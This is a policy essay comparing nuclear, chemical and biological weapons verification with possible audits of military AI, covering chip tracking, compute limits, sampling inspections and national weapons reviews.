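The experts first looked for an instrument that could take unrestricted measurements without being able to extract anything secret. They found none. They turned instead to attributes, agreed properties that a container either has or lacks. As Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, set out, there were three:

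- the container holds plutonium;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material;
- the mass of the plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

The answers came from two instruments. The first, a gamma-ray detector, can identify plutonium and measure its isotope ratio because each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies. The second counts neutrons that arrive almost together, as they do when a single nucleus splits and releases several at once. The rate of these bursts depends mainly on the amount of plutonium-240. Combining that amount with the isotope ratio gives the total mass of plutonium.

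The raw data would have revealed secrets, so the designers put both instruments behind an information barrier, a system that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result. Here the result appeared as red and green lights. The specification required shielded cabinets that let no radio signals in or out, and computers with no hard drives. Programs were stored in read-only memory, and measurements in memory that lost its contents when the power went off. Operators used a few simple switches, and each data line carried information in only one direction. If anyone opened the system during a classified measurement, a separate security circuit cut the power.

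A yes-or-no answer protects the secret only if the question stays the same. Suppose an inspector knows that an object contains at most 8 kg of plutonium and can change the mass threshold before each measurement. The inspector could test at 4 kg, then halve the remaining range each time, and work out the mass to within 250 grams in five measurements. The parties therefore had to agree on the thresholds in advance.

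### Trusting the machine

Hiding the data made it much harder to know whether the equipment was working. A host that wanted to cheat could build a box that always showed a green light. Inspectors would normally test an instrument on known samples taken from the stock under inspection, but those samples were secret too.

The designers therefore gave the machine an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode was in use, so in principle it had to behave the same way in both. Langner and colleagues also describe a pulse generator that imitates a radiation detector. Inspectors could use it to test the electronics without relying on the host's samples.

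Ownership of the equipment was also a problem. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains that if the IAEA supplied a machine, American or Russian security officials would want to examine it using methods they would not disclose. They might then reject it without giving a reason, or never return it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure they had not tampered with it. The three parties agreed that they had to design, build and test the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they settled how.

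Scientists did show that the basic idea worked. American experts demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. In August 2000, in a separate project, they used a second prototype to measure a real weapon pit, the plutonium core of a warhead, while Russian officials watched. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* (2001) reports that the equipment confirmed the declared characteristics without releasing classified information. The equipment tested three further attributes, including the age of the plutonium and the symmetry of the object. The mass threshold was 500 grams because the US government had already disclosed that all its plutonium pits contain at least that much.

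A Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov later built a version with American funding. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes its trial in June 2009. The American observers could not enter the secure area, so they sat in a conference room and, each afternoon, watched a video of that morning's work. To check that the recording was not an old one, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show in the video, and telephoned to ask the operators to wave at the camera.

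The operators measured samples containing 1 to 3.5 kg of plutonium, and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result each time. The machine also shut down as intended when the operators opened a door, cut the power and pressed the emergency stop. To test the secure mode, they filled in the grooves that marked one container as unclassified, so that the machine treated an ordinary sample as a secret one.

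The Russian trial measured no classified object, and the American trial measured one only with American equipment in an American laboratory. Neither trial showed that IAEA inspectors could satisfy themselves that a host had not rigged the machine. Langner and colleagues also report that the American prototypes developed intermittent faults in secure mode, which took a long time to trace because the barrier hid the diagnostic information.

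### Why nobody used it

By November 2001 the parties were close to a model agreement under which a state could not withdraw material it had submitted, except in a few defined circumstances. They had largely settled the arrangements for stores at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. Then, in Shea's account, the new Bush and Putin administrations stopped the work. The Bush administration did not support the 2000 disarmament agenda that had endorsed the initiative, and a separate American-Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium had already drawn attention away from it.

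In September 2002 the three parties declared the task complete. In a joint statement, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002), they told the experts to begin discussing further cooperation "without delay" and promised a review a year later. According to Mayhew, the three never held such discussions. Neither state negotiated an agreement to put the system into use.

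The working group's final report said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That was somewhat generous, since the methods covered only plutonium and VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) records that Shea himself still considered instrument authentication unresolved. The parties had no official cost estimate, though an unofficial one was $10 million a year. They also disagreed about when plutonium had become so hard to recover that monitoring could end.

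Mayhew thinks the parties could have resolved these problems with more time, and blames the failure on the loss of political support. The later work at Sarov is some evidence for his view, at least on the engineering. He adds that being a feasibility study may have made the initiative easier to fund, but also made it easy to abandon. Neither government had promised to submit any particular amount of plutonium, so neither broke a commitment by withdrawing.

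### South Africa opens its files

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It completed six bombs, dismantled them in secret in 1990 and 1991, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. IAEA inspectors began checking its nuclear material that autumn. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the bombs until March 1993, when he also invited the inspectors to see the former weapons sites.

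The agency sent a team that included nuclear-weapons specialists. The country had already dismantled its bombs, so the inspectors measured the highly enriched uranium that the weapons programme had returned. They then went through years of daily operating records to compare the total with the amount that the country's enrichment plant could have produced. At first the figures did not agree, partly because it was hard to measure how much uranium-235 the plant had left in its waste. The agency eventually concluded that the declared amount was consistent with the plant's history. Inspectors also visited the building where technicians had assembled the bombs, checked the remaining components, and watched workers fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari desert.

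South Africa had destroyed most of its design documents before the announcement, which kept the designs from spreading but also deprived the inspectors of evidence. The uranium accounts were still too uncertain to rule out a small hidden stock. The agency based its confidence on the combination of measurements, records, interviews and access to almost any place it asked to see. South Africa had good reason to grant that access because it wanted to rejoin world trade and diplomacy.

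AI systems also have records of this kind, such as training logs, test results and lists of software versions. South Africa's records were more persuasive than documents alone would have been, because the inspectors could check them by weighing the uranium.

### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They counted declared weapons, analysed samples of their contents and watched member states destroy them. By July 2023 the member states had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The inspectors also visit civilian factories that make chemicals with possible military uses.

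The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than nuclear safeguards by letting any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

The convention allows managed access, in which the host may hide agreed secrets but must still answer the inspectors' question. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing for particular banned substances. It can ask the inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a room. But if it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern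 in another way. For example, a host that refused to open a locked workshop might let inspectors take wipe samples from the workshop's ventilation outlet.

OPCW inspectors can run their chemical analyser in a restricted mode that compares each sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so a company's commercial recipe stays private. This works much like the red and green lights of the Trilateral Initiative, although a leak would do the host less harm.

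Governments have rehearsed challenge inspections many times, but no member has requested a real one. Even when OPCW staff found gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, other members relied on consultations and special investigating teams instead. A government that asks for a challenge inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass it. The power to request one may still deter some violations. Nobody can tell from the record how well managed access would work against a military that was actively hiding something.

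### Biological weapons, which nobody inspects

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons but provides no inspectors and no routine way to check compliance. Members are supposed to submit yearly reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories, but many do not. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

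British and American experts had visited four Soviet laboratories in January 1991, under a separate arrangement. They became convinced that the work was military, but their hosts offered peaceful explanations that they could not disprove. The same fermentation tank can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it in hours. Counting stocks of bacteria is also of little use, because a few living cells are enough to regrow a destroyed tonne.

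From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection protocol that included declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and more expensive. The members have not agreed on a verification system since.

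### What made inspection possible

In the nuclear cases, inspectors could measure a physical property closely tied to the claim. A missile with three warheads, for example, gives off more neutrons than the same missile with one. An AI model is closer to the biological case, because its owner can copy the weights in minutes and the same model might sort radar tracks in one installation and select targets in another. Engineers are developing digital counterparts of the information barrier, but a barrier needs an agreed property to report, such as the isotope ratio for plutonium, and nobody has yet agreed on one for AI models.

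The objects inspected also changed slowly. American inspectors could use neutron benchmarks from 1989 for years because a missile design changes little once in service, and a sealed container of plutonium is nearly the same a decade later. Chemical inspectors have less time, since a plant can switch products, but the equipment and residues usually remain. A finding about missile-warning software could be out of date after the next upgrade, perhaps within days.

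Finally, the host had a reason to cooperate. Under the INF Treaty and New START, a government that obstructed foreign inspectors risked losing its own access to the other side's bases. South Africa inspected nobody in return, but it wanted others to believe that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons. Challenge inspections are meant to work without either motive, but they have never been tried. Military AI could meet this condition more easily than the other two. The United States, China and Russia are all building systems that worry their rivals, so each has something to gain from seeing the others' systems.

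## What states would declare, and what inspectors could count

A nuclear safeguards agreement begins with a list of how much material a state has, in what form and where. An audit of military AI would also need a list, starting with data centres and chips, which inspectors can visit and count. The list would then cover software, decisions and accidents, which no scale or detector can measure. No state makes such a declaration to an international body today.

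The most detailed proposals concern large AI systems in general rather than military ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapt an IAEA framework to cover anyone who runs thousands of high-end AI chips for months at a time. Owners would declare which chips they have and what work the chips did. A verifier would then check that the declared work took place as described and followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A cheater would target whichever check was easiest to beat, so the system would be about as strong as its weakest check.

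### Translating the IAEA's tools

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She asked which of the agency's individual tools would work on AI. She sorted 24 of them by where their information comes from: the state's own reports, the agency's inspections, or other sources such as news and tips from other governments. For each tool she looked for an equivalent in the development of AI models and another in compute, the processing power used to train or run them. She then applied four tests of feasibility:

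- technical: how complex the tool would be to build;
- institutional: whether one party could build it alone or many governments would have to cooperate;
- political: who would be willing and able to use it;
- temporal: whether it could start within a year or would take years or decades.

She gave her high rating to a database of public information. The IAEA already has one, which twice a day gathers news reports, government publications, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI, covering model releases, patents and hardware shipments, without permission from any state or company.

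Voluntary reporting received a medium rating. States can already tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report more often. AI developers could likewise publicly disclose incidents, outside audits, and the results of attempts to break their models' safeguards. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might encourage them, but reporting would still depend on their consent.

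She gave a low rating to hardware inventories, the counterpart of the itemised list of nuclear material at a plant. A data centre's operator would confidentially list every chip, server, memory unit and network device, and the cooling system, but no central body has the power to demand such a list.

These ratings mostly reflect how soon work on each tool could start. A rival state's general staff would probably rank the three tools in nearly the opposite order, because only the inventory gives inspectors something to check on site.

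Krawec's mapping mainly concerns civilian developers, and its tools would work differently for armed forces. Voluntary reporting would lose much of its appeal, because armed forces face no legislation that they could head off by being open. The public database would work better, at least for states that advertise their contracts. For instance, the Pentagon's call for missile-warning software revealed the required response time and the plan for direct machine-to-machine links. A database built from such notices would contain far more about the United States than about Russia or China.

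### Buildings, chips and training runs

A state could declare each data centre's location, power supply and chips. Leaving out a very large one would be risky because satellite images could reveal it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures sites in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

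Those estimates assume that the owner is not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the seabed as a hiding place. Power and cooling would be manageable there, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and common faults in such clusters require someone to unplug and reseat a connector. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely.

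For reasons like these, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. The time future chips take to answer servers in known places could also show roughly where they are, if engineers could stop owners from tampering with the chips.

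Chips are easier to track at the factory than afterwards. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An undeclared purchase would leave a gap between the makers' sales records and the buyers' declarations. The research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work, still enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips.

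A declaration would have to give the types of AI chips as well as their numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips from one family in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would move nearly all AI chips into declared and monitored sites. Its notes cite START I, the American-Soviet treaty of 1991, under which inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

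A state could declare the dates, chips and total number of operations for each large training run. Inspectors might detect an undeclared run from electricity use that no declared work explains, or from a new model whose abilities exceed what its declared training could have produced. Staff could also reveal it in interviews or as whistleblowers. However, a state could spread the work over several sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. Inspectors would therefore have to watch fairly small sites as well.

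### What a military would have to add

Besides checking hardware and training runs, an auditor of military AI also wants to know which models the armed forces use and how they use them. The proposals for checking compute cover these questions in little detail, but some methods from other kinds of auditing would carry over.

A state could register every model it had cleared for military use, along with the model's digital fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters a weight, so each retrained version would need a new entry. An inspector who found a model on an operational machine could compute its fingerprint and check it against the register. This would reveal unregistered models only on machines the inspector could reach. For other machines, outsiders would depend on contracts, defectors and captured equipment.

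The register could list each model's function, though functions change over time, as Project Maven's did. An inspector could compare the declared function with the other systems the model is connected to. For example, software declared as sorting drone footage for analysts has no obvious need for a link to a list of targets.

Points of human authorisation are the places where a person must approve an action before it goes ahead. A state could declare who decides at each one, what that person sees and how long a review takes. Inspectors could then check the declaration against the machine's records. If one officer approved 600 targets in a ten-hour shift, the reviews averaged at most a minute each, so the officer cannot have followed a declared five-minute procedure. The state could falsify the records, so inspectors would want to compare them with logs from another system, much as the IAEA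 compares a shipper's accounts with the receiver's.

The main danger with test summaries is that a state leaves out the failures. To make this harder, the state could give the inspectorate a sealed list of planned tests in advance. When inspectors later opened the list, the state would have to show a result for each test or explain why it was missing. A state could still rehearse in private and list only the tests it expected to pass.

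Other people often witness incidents, which makes them harder to hide. A crashed drone leaves wreckage, and investigators of civilian harm interview survivors. An unusually low number of reported malfunctions can also be suspicious. If similar systems malfunction about once in 10,000 hours and a state reports none in 100,000 hours, the chance of this is about 1 in 22,000, assuming that malfunctions occur independently and at a steady rate. The calculation is useful only if enough other states report honestly to establish the normal rate.

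A full declaration would also help an enemy. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership of chips less sensitive than their use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A list of authorisation points, by contrast, would show an attacker whom to deceive or kill. Governments may resist declaring even hardware. Barnett (2026) expects in *The Closing Window* that some will want to keep their military data centres out of any tracking scheme, and that some may stockpile chips before one begins.

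### How far chips resemble plutonium

People who advocate tracking AI chips compare them to fissile material. The comparison has considerable merit, because both are physical, countable and very hard to make, and a state needs large amounts of either for the most ambitious projects.

The comparison between chips and nuclear material weakens once the chips are running. To make a bomb, a state has to take plutonium out of its civilian plant, and inspectors watch for that movement. A chip can switch from processing medical images to processing radar tracks without leaving its rack, so counting chips would not reveal the change.

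The closest equivalent to a plutonium balance would be a balance of chip time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Inspectors could subtract the hours needed for the declared work and ask about the rest. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, and inspectors can account for chip time to within 5%, the unexplained 5% would be about 6 × 10^24 operations a year. The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, so a state could hide six such runs in the measurement error, a weakness that plutonium accounts share.

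Model weights can be copied, a problem that nuclear inspectors never had with uranium or plutonium. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit connection could transfer in about 13 minutes. A state that deleted a dangerous model could not easily prove that it had kept no copy.

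Many military systems need little compute. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and their methods are not meant to cover it. A drone can recognise vehicles using a model that runs on a cheap onboard processor. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips out of their analysis. Counting high-end chips would therefore do little about autonomous weapons and would help most with strategic AI built on very large models, such as a system that merges many kinds of intelligence into one assessment.

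### Checking 295 chips out of 10,000

Where counting does help, inspectors need not count everything. Suppose a state has declared N chips at a site and has secretly removed r of them. The inspectors pick n entries from the list at random and look for each chip. Any particular missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of not being picked. The chance that the inspectors pick none of the missing chips is therefore roughly (1 − n/N)^r. If they are willing to accept a risk b of missing the removal, they set that expression equal to b and solve for n:

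n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/r))

Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. Inspectors would need to check only about 295 chips at random, less than 3% of the total, to have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

The number of chips inspectors must check depends heavily on how many are missing. If the state has removed only ten, they must check about 2,600, and if it has removed only one, they must check 9,500. The size of the site hardly matters as long as the missing share stays the same. For a million chips with 10,000 missing, a sample of 300 is enough, but if only 100 are missing, the sample rises to about 29,500. Inspectors therefore have to decide how few missing chips would matter before they can choose a sample. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 290 days.

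Random checks of this kind can test whether a state's declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because a chip the state never declared cannot turn up in the sample. Inspectors must also be able to tell a real chip from an empty casing and to stop the host from moving chips between halls ahead of them.

Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still not know what the chips had been used for. All 10,000 could be in place whether they had spent the year forecasting the weather or training a model to pick targets. To tell the difference, inspectors would need evidence about the computation, such as a proof that the chips ran only the declared work.

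### Does AI have a significant quantity?

The IAEA can choose its samples because it has decided how much material matters, which for plutonium is 8 kg. That figure is debatable, but the physics behind it does not change. Proposals for AI usually use the number of operations in a training run instead. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, four would outlaw training above a set level, but those levels differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The largest runs have probably already passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

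Any fixed number also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. To measure how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability, which let them compare old and new models that had been evaluated on different tests. They estimated faster gains than earlier studies had, but their results were broadly consistent with those studies.

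Estimates of the yearly rate vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the main estimates. Barnett also works at MIRI, which has argued for international limits on AI development. A commenter on the article's LessWrong version thought its figure was too high, but that a common estimate of threefold was too low.

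Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability now takes 10^26 operations, and governments ban all runs above 10^25 to leave a margin. The table shows how long the margin would last.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Where the rate comes from | Operations needed after two years | Time until the ability falls below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Low end of the range that Barnett cites | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years and 1 month |
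| 10-fold | Best guess published by Epoch AI | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the limit would need revising about every two years, which is quick for a treaty. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of using a model of a given quality fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but the drop partly reflects competition between sellers and does not show how much compute a state would need to train such a model.

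Someone with a small hidden cluster may not benefit as much from algorithmic progress as a large laboratory. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two innovations that help most at large scale. If that pattern holds, a limit would stay effective for longer at small sites. Ho finds the argument suggestive but notes that it extrapolates from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the runs in question. He also describes training a small model on the output of a large one, a shortcut that favours small clusters. In an early example, developers kept 97% of a model's abilities using 3% of its original training compute.

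Growth in computing power would also make the limit outdated. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. As compute becomes more plentiful, more organisations will be able to exceed any fixed number of operations, many of them for harmless purposes. If an inspectorate never changed its limit, it would have more and more runs to examine, while the dangerous ability could be reached with fewer operations than the limit.

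The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on conversion times. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage thinks the equivalent time for AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some important changes, though the most dangerous activities might take months. Building a data centre or training a large model is slow enough for monthly inspections to catch, but copying a finished model onto a military network is too fast.

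AI could still have a rough, narrow counterpart to the significant quantity. Inspectors could estimate how many chips of a given type a state would need to run a known model fast enough for a stated military task, such as assessing a missile warning within two seconds. That number would be a sensible value for r in the sampling formula. It would apply only to that model and task, and inspectors would have to recalculate it whenever a smaller model could do the same job.

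## Who tests and reviews military AI today

Much of what a state could declare about its military AI, such as test results and incident reports, would come from checks its own armed forces should already be making. An international auditor could not repeat years of testing on every system, so it would have to decide how much to trust the state's results. That depends on who produced them, what those people had access to, and what they stood to gain from a good result.

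### From requirement to incident report

Suppose an army wants a small attack drone that can find and strike a tank after jamming cuts its radio link. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) report in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for SIPRI, that Russian jamming has led Ukraine to use drones that carry out part of an attack on their own.

The army first writes down what the drone must do, in terms it can test. It might require the drone, in daylight at 500 metres, to recognise at least 90% of tanks and mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. Goussac and Boulanin want militaries to consider such standards at this stage because it may be difficult to add safeguards later. An outside auditor would also need these figures to check them against the evidence.

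The contract then specifies what the supplier must deliver and prove. If it does not give the army the right to see the training data and test logs, the army may be unable to show them to an inspector years later.

The supplier tests the drone first, usually on data it has chosen. Government engineers then check it against the requirement in simulations and on test ranges. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use it in realistic conditions, ideally against people trying to defeat it. These tests can cover only a sample of the situations the drone will meet.

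Lawyers review the weapon, a senior official approves it, and units receive it. The supplier keeps sending software updates, and the units may or may not report failures.

These steps produce dated documents, and an auditor could learn a lot by comparing them. If the lawyers reviewed version 3 of the software and the drones now run version 7, someone should be able to say who checked the four updates made since the review.

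### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a member state studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. For the drone, a lawyer needs the test results to answer the last question, because they show how often it confuses tanks with tractors.

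China, Russia and the United Kingdom belong to the protocol. The United States does not, but its own rules require legal reviews. The protocol does not prescribe a review method, require states to publish their findings, or assign an outside body to check that reviews take place. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) notes that few states are open about their reviews and that states generally do little to carry out the duty. Goussac and Boulanin regard the reviews as confidence-building measures among states as well as legal safeguards, but rivals can draw little confidence from reviews they cannot see.

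AI also makes it harder to decide what needs reviewing. The protocol does not define "new", so states can disagree about whether a retrained model counts as new. It also leaves open whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". If such software is not, systems such as Lavender and Gospel might not require review.

### The United States

The United States has unusually detailed public rules on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing and a design that lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Many autonomous weapons must also pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, with the head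 of research joining the first and the head of acquisition the second. The deputy secretary can waive these senior reviews in urgent cases, but not the legal review. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes a newer requirement to notify Congress of such waivers.

The directive leaves out much of military AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that it does not apply to cyber tools. Breaking Defense reports that supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles are exempt from senior review if they target equipment and not people. Software that only proposes targets also does not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the whole chain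 of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Some of the 2023 rules described here may have changed. If the directive is revised every year, an auditor would have to establish which version applied when officials approved a particular weapon.

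The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the American tester most independent of the armed services. Congress created it in 1983, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

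The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June, would expand the same office's role by making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. It would also write the directive's review process into law, require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An outside auditor could use the repository to learn the normal failure rate, which is needed to judge whether a state was under-reporting. Congress was still considering the bill in early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones.

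The Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the deadlines that followed in December. If these changes produce more weapons to test, a test office with half its former staff will have less time for each.

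### Britain, NATO and China

Britain spreads the work across its defence ministry. A directive of November 2024 sets rules for every defence project that includes AI, and each command has named a senior officer to see that its procedures follow the ministry's principles. The ministry's science laboratory assesses the risks of what suppliers offer. According to Kwik, British policy requires legal reviews at key points in procurement and again after any change in a system's use or capability. This will give reviewers a lot of work, because Britain now prefers to field a basic version of a system quickly and improve it in service. It aims to complete digital programmes within three years and equipment programmes within five.

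NATO leaves the testing and legal review of national weapons to its members. Its revised 2024 AI strategy sets common principles, such as lawfulness and reliability, and includes plans for a shared testing network. The alliance also buys some systems itself, including a version of the Pentagon's Maven system in 2025, about six months after first outlining what it needed. Members that rely on the same software have a common interest in its test results, which makes NATO a natural place to try audits among allies.

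China publishes much less. Military regulations in force since February 2022 provide for performance tests, operational tests and further assessment in service, a sequence much like the American one. In 2018 China told the autonomous weapons talks that national reviews of new weapons had some value. But it has published no detailed counterpart to Directive 3000.09 showing which officials must approve an autonomous weapon or what evidence they need. This secrecy does not show that Chinese testing is lax. Auditors who relied on published material would in effect penalise openness, giving both governments a reason to publish less.

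### Testing what suppliers claim

Goussac and Boulanin examined how Ukraine, the United States and Britain are speeding up their purchases of military AI. They chose the three as illustrations and do not claim they are typical. They used public documents, a closed workshop, and interviews with officials and other experts.

Ukraine's state-run Brave1 programme, founded in 2023, operates an online marketplace of more than 1,000 products that military units can buy directly. It also helps developers test products in operational conditions, and products reportedly must pass a legal and ethical review. But Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulating AI in defence, because it wants rapid innovation.

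The American Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems in 18 to 24 months, when such purchases usually take several years. Pentagon guidance from 2022 called for standard contract terms on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens if the military cannot use a product in line with its ethical principles. In November 2025, Britain launched a trial of the AI Model Arena, which its Ministry of Defence developed with the British company Advai. The arena runs competing models through the same tests of performance, reliability, robustness and security.

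Goussac and Boulanin insist that demanding assurances from a supplier is different from verifying them. To verify them, a military needs either its own experts or outside evaluators it trusts. The Model Arena comes closest to such verification among the three countries' measures, though a standard test is better suited to comparing models than to predicting how one will behave inside a particular weapon.

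The study could not establish how far Ukraine, the United States or Britain puts its principles into practice. Little is public about how Ukraine conducts its reviews. American documents do not explain how the Pentagon fits legal, safety and ethical checks into the shorter schedules, and Britain's procurement model does not specify how the country's commitments on responsible AI affect a purchase. All three governments are fairly open by military standards. If researchers who could interview officials were unable to answer these questions, an international auditor would need a right to see internal records.

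### Checking again after fielding

Kwik argues that even careful testing before fielding is not enough for AI, and gives two hypothetical examples. In one, drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern on local clothing, seen from a certain angle, causes a software error. In the other, officers under pressure type urgent-sounding requests into a chatbot that helps them analyse targets. The urgent wording leads the chatbot to favour speed over accuracy, and it wrongly identifies civilians as targets.

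Rules on repeat reviews would usually miss both problems. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of a variant if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. In Kwik's examples, nothing about the systems had changed, but people had discovered flaws that were there from the start. A register of digital fingerprints would not have helped, because the fielded model would have matched its entry throughout. Belgium's procedure comes closer to what Kwik wants, since it calls for reassessment when relevant new information appears after a review.

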